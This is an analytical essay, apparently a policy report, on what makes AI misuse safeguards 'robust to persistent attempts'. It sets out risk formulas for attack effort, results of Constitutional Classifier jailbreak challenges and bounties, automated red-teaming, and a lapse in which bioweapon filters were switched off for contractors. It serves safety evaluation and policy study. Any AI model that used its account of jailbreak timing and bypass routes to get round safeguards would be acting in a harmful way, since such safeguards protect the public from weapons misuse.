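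Anthropic can say in its defence that it disclosed its interpretation, acknowledged others and gave its reasons, so that anyone could disagree in public. Karnofsky thinks writing the report also improved the company's behaviour by helping staff see which parts of the argument mattered most and where it was weak. When people later proposed changing the safeguards or granting an exemption, their colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

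He also explains why it is difficult to leave the judgement to outsiders. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and if the reviewer then criticised the company unfairly, the company could hardly respond without revealing secrets. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might donate to those organisations, which makes it hard to find a reviewer who is impartial and appears so. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

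These real difficulties are reasons for Anthropic to take its time arranging a review, but they don't make its own verdict more reliable. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise the interpretation but not change it. Anthropic could also have published the interpretation before the final tests, which would have taken little effort and needed no reviewer.

Outsiders are even worse placed to judge the threat models. In the table that matches evidence to the standard, Anthropic's only entry for the threat modelling criterion is that the details are internal. Under the obstacles reading, the whole argument depends on having chosen the right paths, so the public can't check its most important step. In the companion account, Anthropic says it withheld the details to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely.

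That is a good reason, and hardly anyone would want a company to publish a ranked list of ways to build a biological weapon. But Anthropic planned to share its confidential list of worrying capabilities with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. It could share the threat models with vetted experts in the same way and let them publish a verdict without the details. Outsiders can also test some of the assumptions without secret information. The most important of these is whether a novice needs months of advice or a single good plan, which researchers could study with a difficult but harmless laboratory task.

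## The reading that the cost of an attack must be measured and weighed

Anthropic thought nobody could put a sound number on the risk, so it described the obstacles to misuse in words. People who hold the quantified reading would calculate a number anyway and show how uncertain it is. They think safeguards meet the standard if the measured effort needed to defeat them keeps the estimated risk below a stated level. A jeweller might choose a safe the same way. Any safe can be broken into eventually, so the jeweller asks how long a burglar with a drill would need, how many burglars would stay that long and how much they could carry off.

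Under this reading, "persistent" refers to how long attackers keep trying before they give up. Safeguards are "robust" if they keep the risk under a set limit because few attackers keep trying long enough to succeed. This fits the footnote in which Anthropic said that a pass mark for red-teaming depends on monitoring and the speed of the response, because a risk calculation can include both. But Anthropic's policy contains no numerical risk limit, so anyone who reads it this way has to supply one.

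This reading has two main texts, though neither was written to interpret Anthropic's phrase. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a procedure for judging safeguards. Three months later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) added the arithmetic. Clymer works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and some of the co-authors work at AISI.

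### Stating the requirement

Under AISI's procedure, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and, ideally, which attackers it has in mind and what assumptions it is making. It can derive the requirement from its own policies. For example, a rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it argues that the safeguards satisfy the requirement and will continue to. AISI wants third parties to gather or check the evidence, and sees value in publishing the argument, with redactions if necessary.

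A developer that followed the first step would have to describe the attacker, which Anthropic's Deployment Standard did not do. But the five steps don't include a threshold for passing. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) discusses what developers should measure and what threshold they should set for a given level of risk. It presents the Clymer safety case as one possible answer.

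Clymer and colleagues define the attacker as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold, T, perhaps measured in deaths or financial damage per year. The developer sets T by converting its own qualitative risk levels into numbers, so that the model with safeguards is about as dangerous as a model without them at some lower level of capability.

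For Anthropic, T could be the risk from an unguarded model just below the CBRN-3 threshold. That is more definite than "tolerably low", which is how *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the misuse risk it aims to show. But someone would still have to estimate how dangerous that unguarded model is.

### Measuring the effort

Specialists in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests. They keep it from the people who build the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's.

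Each tester's result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Suppose one tester gets nothing for 40 hours and then gets 20 answers in the next hour, while another gets one answer every two hours. Both have about 20 answers after 41 hours, so a single average would not distinguish them, even though probably only the first has found a universal jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues want the estimate to be conservative, so they give the testers advantages. The developer hires people for their skill at defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and avoids anyone who owns shares in the company. It drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Testers can use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They can also pick the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs the answers their project requires.

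Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test this way. If the developer actually banned testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

Patching causes a different problem, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer in an afternoon, while a novice might have use for only three a day. The developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three successful requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner.

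### From hours to yearly risk

A developer that has measured how many hours an attack takes still has to decide whether that is long enough. OpenAI lists "success per resources" among the evidence it might use. But according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI gives no proof in advance that its safeguards suffice and leaves that judgment to an internal advisory group.

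Clymer and colleagues convert the hours into risk with an "uplift model," which treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 300 answers from an unguarded model and can use three a day, so the work takes 100 days. If defeating the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 160 days as they would have had after 100 without safeguards. The safeguards reduce the risk because some people would spend 100 days on the project but not 160.

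The yearly risk with a given version of the model is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how attackers' time varies from person to person. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and then with no model, and subtracts the second result from the first. The printed formula for the second calculation uses the success curve for an unguarded model. This is presumably a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for people without the assistant.

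A simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. Suppose 200 people a year try to carry out a mass-casualty attack with a model's help. Anyone who gets past the safeguards gains an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The risk limit is 0.5 per cent a year, or one extra attack every 200 years.

| Hours needed to defeat the safeguards | Share of attackers who persist that long | Attackers who get through per year | Extra yearly risk | Within the limit? |
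|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 120 | 6% | No |
| 50 | 20% | 40 | 2% | No |
| 500 | 2% | 4 | 0.2% | Yes |

The limit allows ten of the 200 attackers, or 5 per cent, to get through each year. If doubling the hours halves the number who persist, as it does on average between the last two rows, the pass mark is 200 hours. This figure can't be calculated without all the other inputs.

The table also shows that a large increase in the hours an attack takes can make little difference to the risk. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. In the example, raising the time from a few minutes to five hours would cut the risk by only about 40 per cent, because almost all attackers persist for a few minutes and most would persist for five hours.

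### Which input moves the result most

The example multiplies its inputs, so doubling the number of attackers has the same effect as doubling the share who persist or the chance of success. The input that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values. The next table starts from the 500-hour case, which has a risk of 0.2 per cent, and changes one input at a time, using ranges that are also invented.

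| Input | Range | Extra yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 50 to 800 | 0.05% to 0.8% |
| Share who persist for 500 hours | 0.5% to 8% | 0.05% to 0.8% |
| Added chance of success after getting through | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 | 0.02% to 2% |
| Hours needed to defeat the safeguards | 1,000 to 250 | 0.1% to 0.4% |

The chance of success changes the result most. The hours change it least, and are the only input that stays within the 0.5 per cent limit across its whole range. A red team could be wrong by more than a factor of two, but a developer can repeat a red-team exercise with new people, and can't do the same for an attack that has never happened. The model causes one extra attack in 80,000 years if the first three inputs are all at their favourable ends, and one about every three years if they are all at their unfavourable ends.

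*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern for cyberattacks. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. Their estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. That cap does little to limit disagreement about very rare events. In the table, the top of the range for the probability of success is less than half a percentage point above the bottom, but it implies a hundred times the risk.

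Analysts can estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into stages and multiplying the chances of completing each one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for biological attacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They point out that a model may help a great deal with the stages that need information but barely change the overall chance of success if the physical stages remain very hard. Analysts will understate the risk, however, if they count only one route through a stage that has several. If an attacker can try two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance of completing it is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.

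Clymer and colleagues also treat the number of attempts as fixed, although an easy jailbreak might tempt people who would not otherwise try. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. For this one, the developer could assume more attackers than it expects.

### Watching for changes after release

If somebody published a universal jailbreak in the 500-hour case, all 200 attackers would get through, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.2 to 10 per cent if the jailbreak kept working. Every change in the second table has a smaller effect. A calculation made on release day is therefore of little use unless the developer keeps it up to date.

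In the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, the red team keeps working after release, perhaps as part of a bounty scheme, and searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. The developer buys black-market jailbreaks if the price falls below what a novice might pay. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

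To check whether responding within a month is quick enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because novices need time to exploit the help. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a response within one month would keep it below.

Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary. It would be far too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 had the same weakness. But Clymer and colleagues tie the response to a threshold that the developer sets beforehand, and Anthropic's monitoring plan mostly lacked such a threshold.

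### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Critics of this approach object that nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, how long they would persist or how often they would succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a broader version of this point about draft American guidance on misuse. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that threat modelling was not advanced enough for developers to follow such recommendations without significant uncertainty.

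Later attempts to produce the numbers support this. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. These figures suggest the experts were worried, but they don't measure how many attackers would give up after 50 hours. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biological risk in 2026 and concluded that the evidence was too thin. They did not assign even illustrative values to the number of attacks or the harm from each.

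Defenders reply that a deployment decision involves the same guesses, whether or not anybody writes them down. In the 500-hour case, four attackers a year get through, so the release stays within the limit only if each has less than a 1 in 800 chance of success. A company that accepts this limit and releases the model implicitly assumes that the true chance is lower. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when one writes "unlikely" and another writes "plausible".

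A rough calculation can still do harm, even though the reply is right that the company is making a bet. "0.4 per cent" looks like a measurement, whereas a reader can easily see that "unlikely" is a judgement. The calculation is also easy to manipulate. In the 500-hour case, a success rate of 1 in 500 gives a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent, which fails, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives 0.4 per cent, which passes. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose the lower rate, and nobody could prove that rate wrong.

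Clymer and colleagues do not fully solve this problem. They rely on "expert assessment" to show that the inputs to the uplift model are conservative, and a developer could choose experts who share its optimism. Always choosing the most cautious value isn't a good solution either because, as they say, false alarms could burden companies unnecessarily.

A better protection would be to have outsiders estimate the inputs before anyone knows the red-team results. They needn't all be specialists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, generalists with strong prediction records, forecast a laboratory trial's results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts did. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. This makes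 it easier to agree on an input, though the agreed input may still be wrong.

### What the numbers can decide now

Nobody can yet calculate the yearly risk from a model with safeguards precisely enough to base a release decision on whether it is 0.4 or 0.6 per cent. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, even for cyberattacks, where there are far more past cases to learn from.

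Comparisons are more reliable because the unknown inputs that both sides share cancel out. In the example, raising the time an attack takes from 50 hours to 500 cuts the risk to a tenth, whether there are 20 attackers or 20,000, and whatever their chance of success. The result depends only on what share of attackers persist that long. A developer could use such a comparison to choose between two versions of a classifier guard, or to decide whether a cheaper guard would reduce protection too much.

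The method can also settle a yes-or-no question when the estimate is far from the limit. In their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to the most advanced models adds about $68 billion a year in harm, against a reference limit of $1 billion. The estimate is proportional to a figure for total cybercrime damage that could be five times too high, but correcting for that still leaves about $14 billion. They don't make a strong claim about access for vetted customers, because that answer changes with the inputs.

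Even the first result is less certain than the wide margin suggests, since they chose many of the other inputs themselves. They cite no source for their figures on how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm, which is where the quantified reading most needs evidence. Red-teaming and audits of identity checks and account security could supply some of it.

Developers could adopt explicit triggers without waiting for better estimates. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how they reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge. A company could go further and promise to restrict access if the time testers need to bypass its safeguards falls below 200 hours, or if a public universal jailbreak survives for more than a month. Critics who thought 200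 hours was far too low could say so before the release, and an independent red team could later check whether the company had kept its promise.

Anthropic's policy did not require any of this, so the quantified reading is a weak account of what the company had promised, even though it defines "persistent" more exactly than the policy does. It is stronger as a proposal for how to apply the standard. A developer could accept Anthropic's view that the total risk is unknowable and still publish the hours, the range it assumed for each of the other inputs, and the result that would make it withdraw the model.

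## Anthropic's 2026 policy, other developers and EU rules

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it named the protections it already had and promised not to weaken them, but it did not adopt a numerical test.

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that can give novices about as much help as the old CBRN-3 threshold described. The protections include classifier guards at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones, the Constitutional Classifiers. They also include vetting of exempted users, red-teaming, bounties, threat intelligence and security controls.

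This is the baseline reading, in which safeguards meet the standard if they are no weaker than a named set already in use. Compliance can be checked at any time, but it may not be enough if attacks get stronger, just as a flood wall kept at its 2025 height may not hold back a higher river.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the rule in version 3.0 without explaining why. They suggest the company may have concluded that these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

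### What became of the old phrase

The phrase "robust to persistent attempts" does not appear in version 3.4. In an appendix on the AI Safety Levels, Anthropic explains that it had found it "overly rigid" to list controls for future levels of capability. It now prefers to state what a developer should have to argue, and about which attackers. It still uses the AI Safety Levels to describe the protections on existing models.

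This explanation does not fit the deployment standard well, because Anthropic had already replaced that standard's detailed list of safeguards with a required result in October 2024. For today's models, the 2026 plan is closer to a list of controls than the text it replaced was.

The phrase still appears in the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a set of public goals that the policy requires the company to maintain. Anthropic says it hopes and expects its current measures to remain sufficient for its goal of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse a potentially dangerous capability". It adds that it can and will keep up the rigour of its protections, but can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers adapt.

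Anthropic now commits to the protections but treats their robustness as a goal. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to restrict or replace a model whose safeguards were not robust. The roadmap includes no such requirement, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Version 3.0 also separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

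For models that help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

That wording is the nearest successor to the old phrase, and it is clearer in one respect, because an attacker who gets one good answer and then loses access has not bypassed the safeguards reliably or sustainably. But Anthropic would accept either restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse, and quick detection is a poor substitute for restrictions if the attacker needs only one session.

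Anthropic's recommendation is stricter for novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The stricter recommendation applies when a model can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities. For such models, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably.

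Anthropic's own plan changes much less. The company would extend protections "at least as strong" as the ASL-3 ones to more uses of the model, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them.

| Text | Wording | Attacker named | Pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Standard, 2024 to 2026 | "Robust to persistent attempts" at misuse | Attackers with realistic access and resources | Seven criteria, none with a number | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
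| 2026 plan, known weapons | "Maintain or improve on" ASL-3 protections | None | Guards at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| 2026 recommendation, known weapons | "Difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" | Individuals and relatively small teams | A strong argument | Ideally, third parties |
| 2026 plan, novel weapons | At least as strong as ASL-3 protections, for more uses | None | The same protections as a minimum | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
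| 2026 recommendation, novel weapons | Attackers unlikely to jailbreak models reliably | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers | A strong argument, to a higher standard | Ideally, third parties |
| 2026 recommendation, automated research | Attackers unlikely to jailbreak models reliably | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | A strong argument, to a higher standard | Ideally, third parties |

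For known weapons, the gap between the plan and the recommendation may not matter much, because Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendation continuously, though it can't guarantee this. It makes no such statement about novel weapons. The 2025 safeguards were meant to stop what Anthropic calls threat actors with relatively modest resources and expertise. A company could satisfy the plan for novel weapons by applying the same safeguards to more subjects, even if a well-funded laboratory regularly got past them.

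The last row of the table may already apply. Its threshold is met once AI can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or once automated research plausibly helps to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 it had determined that this threshold was met. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic says it doesn't think that model meets the threshold, though it is uncertain. If this finding is right, Anthropic's own recommendation now calls for safeguards that hold against teams backed by leading states.

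Zvi Mowshowitz finds this division suspect. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that if keeping the world safe requires following the recommendations, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can reply that it never claimed its own plan would be enough, and that a company acting alone can't make the world safe. That is a fair reply about the total risk, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would release a particular model whose safeguards it expected well-resourced attackers to defeat.

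### The case for a fixed baseline

Judging whether obstacles are "significant" takes a good deal of knowledge about weapons and attackers. It is easier to check whether a guard is switched on, whether a bounty is still open, or whether a new classifier blocks the attacks that the old one blocked. If Anthropic cancelled its bounty, outsiders would notice and could say that the company had dropped part of the named set.

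A developer that commits to a baseline also promises only what it can control. Anthropic controls how much it spends on classifiers, but not how clever next year's jailbreaks will be. If it promised to defeat all of them, it would probably fail, and people trust a company's promises less after it breaks one.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, share Karnofsky's worry that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that nobody will follow. A company that only has to keep its existing protections has less to lose by admitting that its models are dangerous.

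In one case, though, nobody noticed that the safeguards were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had disabled blocking for contractors' conversations, most of which could be open-ended. The setting also disabled logging, so the conversations never reached review. Anthropic later used one of its models to check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic also conceded that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

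The episode supports the baseline reading in one way. A safeguard that is switched off is weaker than one that is switched on under any theory of robustness, and the only exemptions in the named set are for trusted users under access controls. But outsiders learned of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it. Anyone who has the logs can check a baseline, but in this case there were no logs.

### How low the floor is

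The baseline is also unclear. The "initial" Constitutional Classifiers could be the ones in the public challenge of early 2025 or the ones released with Claude Opus 4 that May, which Anthropic had warned might be less robust. The policy's link on "ASL-3 protections" leads to the May announcement, which suggests that the Opus 4 version is meant. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises protections at least as rigorous as those it had "today", in a passage dated 22 February 2026. It had been improving its protections for nine months by then, so this baseline is presumably higher.

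The difference would matter if Anthropic wanted to relax its guards, perhaps because they blocked too many biology students. Suppose the guards of February 2026 took twice as long to break as those of May 2025. A new version halfway between the two would satisfy the policy's wording on classifiers but violate the roadmap's.

The promise to "maintain or improve" safeguards also allows Anthropic to weaken them if it discloses the change. Anthropic says in a footnote that its column of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. One of those commitments concerns Risk Reports, the assessments it publishes every three to six months. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep to the description or record noteworthy departures from it, usually in a later report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes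 don't significantly increase the risk.

Williams and Freund count the ASL-3 protections among Anthropic's unconditional commitments, though they call these commitments relatively modest. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard in version 3.0. But they note that, with the old language about pausing gone, it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to keep even these commitments.

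### When attackers improve and the guards don't

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that the danger can grow while safeguards stay the same. A better model gives more help to anyone who bypasses the safeguards, and better tools make them easier to bypass.

The invented example of 200 attackers a year shows how quickly this can happen. If a stronger model raises each successful attacker's added chance of causing a disaster from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, the yearly risk in the 500-hour case rises from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, past the 0.5 per cent limit, although the safeguards have not changed. If new tools also cut the time an attack takes from 500 hours to 50, so that 40 attackers get through instead of four, the risk reaches 8 per cent. The developer has kept its baseline in both cases.

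Anthropic's phrase "at least as robust" can be read in three ways. If the comparison uses the testers and methods of 2025, the safeguards are exactly as robust as before. If it uses today's testers and methods, the old and new safeguards may both be broken in an afternoon and still count as equally robust. Under the third reading, the safeguards must resist today's attackers for as long as the first ones resisted the attackers of 2025. Only this reading would require safeguards to keep up with attackers. Anthropic's wording doesn't require that, and its refusal to assure a level of effectiveness against future attackers suggests that it didn't intend to.

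Anthropic's research shows that attack tools are improving. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal from February, when the company warned that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its tests could simulate. The goal was to build an internal method that could match the hundreds of participants in its bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had moderate confidence that it could do this by January 2027, and it finished in October 2026.

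Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. Both used the same eight questions and three generations of the classifiers in Anthropic's products, which made 24 pairs of question and classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

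The comparison overstates the gain in speed if bounty hunters worked only in their spare time, because they may have put in few hours each week. Anthropic also ran and judged the contest itself, and an outsider may not have its computing power or its knowledge of the safeguards. Still, if a company can automate this work in 2026, some attackers will probably be able to do so later.

Defenders can also run the same system before each release and fix the holes it finds, so an attacker has to find one it missed. This could make the real safeguards much stronger than the baseline, and it is the best reason to think that Anthropic will do more than it has promised. The reason is weaker because the promise does not require the company to keep running the system and act on the results, and Anthropic removed the goal from its roadmap after meeting it.

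### GovAI's verdict and the question of who judges

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it, because the roadmap and the Risk Reports give outsiders more information, and no other leading developer explained its release decisions in such a structured way. They think whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

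They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

Anthropic has since partly answered the complaint. Under version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they comment on the strength of the reasoning, which the yearly check on procedure still doesn't cover. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The 2025 policy didn't require either of them to approve a release.

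A full review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. Anthropic's announcement in November doesn't clearly trigger this rule, because the company said it had met the threshold but didn't say that any particular model had. In October, Anthropic also agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

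The same report says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the purpose was to make sure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. A fixed baseline would not have required the pause, since it lets a company keep its 2025 protections and release whatever it likes. Anthropic had noted in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The pause is evidence that a company can act more cautiously than its written policy requires. It is weaker evidence about the policy itself, because Anthropic is also free to resume releases.

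### Rivals' safeguards and European law

Anthropic has tied its baseline loosely to what other developers do. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it. It won't necessarily delay a release in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome the commitment as support for a race to the top. It could raise minimum standards over time, but only if competitors invest in better safeguards and reveal enough about them for Anthropic to judge.

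Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar safety frameworks, and Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of its first policy. Some companies also use classifiers against biological weapons. But a similar framework need not contain a similar test of safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, leaves an internal advisory group to decide whether its safeguards suffice, so a rival that wanted to match its standard would have to infer it from the group's decisions. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

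The EU AI Act applies to developers of the most capable models, and the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice spells out their duties. Developers are expected to produce Safety and Security Reports, whose contents Williams and Freund think broadly match those of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. It could therefore lower the baseline in its own policy with the board's approval, but this would not reduce its legal duties.

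Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in the companies. A third party with those powers could apply the test of "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent" to every developer, but would still have to decide how difficult circumvention must be.

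## Which attacker the standard should assume

How hard it is to bypass a safeguard depends on who is trying. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed which thieves the Security Standard had to keep out, but for misuse it mentioned only attackers with "realistic access levels and resources". It also expected its security audits to include tests by red-teamers renowned in the industry who had done well in competitions, but set no such qualifications for testers of misuse safeguards.

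Anthropic excluded the strongest thieves because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The same reasoning suggests how to fill the gap. The Deployment Standard can exclude a state weapons laboratory, which gains little from a chatbot that helps beginners, but not professional jailbreakers, because someone can be very good at defeating safeguards and know no biology.

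### Four kinds of resource

An attacker's strength depends on at least four things: knowledge of weapons science, skill at jailbreaking, time, and money or computing power. The novice in the definition of the CBRN-3 threshold knows little about weapons but might jailbreak models as a hobby, hire somebody who does, or copy someone else's method.

Anthropic set up the last of these cases in the uplift trial it described in the 2025 safeguards report. Eight participants with technical backgrounds but no biology experience used a tool that applied an expert-written jailbreak for them. They had some technical trouble, and staff helped them with errors, but they didn't need the expert's skill.

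A novice who buys a jailbreaking method may still have to adapt it. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, testers who had already answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of work to answer the last. If the novice pays a jailbreaker to adapt the method, the jailbreaker sees the questions and may go to the police. Assuming that every novice has a professional's skill would therefore be too pessimistic, but some novices could get most of it.

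Anthropic made the same assumption in another part of the policy. It promised that its tests of whether a model had reached a threshold would consider what realistic attackers could gain from fine-tuning, extra software and "expert prompting". It would be odd to then test the safeguards against attackers without expert help.

The right access can also make skill unnecessary. According to The Next Web, when Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, a job as a red-teamer at one of its vendors would have been enough to avoid them.

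### What the first large tests measured

Anthropic ran two large tests of its classifier guards before it released Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, which lasted two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers, and about 183 were active. They tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. The abstract gives the total effort as over 3,000 hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which may be too high because it relies partly on self-reported hours.

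Nobody answered all ten questions, even though a pass required only half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the guards also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold the system. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty, with only four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend testing with questions that real attackers would need answered.

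The second test was the public challenge, which anyone could enter. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, reports more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work over seven days. Participants faced eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the first, four got past all eight, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic estimated that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. It judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

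The success rate of about 1 per cent (4 of 339) overstates how well the guards resist persistent attackers, because the average participant worked for only about 11 hours. The fastest winner took 33 hours. If the four winners account for 200 of the 3,700 hours, at most 106 other people can have worked that long. So among participants who worked for at least 33 hours, at least 4 in 110 succeeded, and the real share could be much higher. This group is more relevant to a standard about persistent attempts.

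The 50-hour average has the opposite fault. The contest ended after a week, so anyone who would have succeeded on the tenth day counts as a failure and is left out of the average. A typical skilled tester might need considerably longer than 50 hours.

Participants also had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a novice would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic left the guards unchanged all week, so nobody's method stopped working halfway through.

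### Guards closer to those in the product

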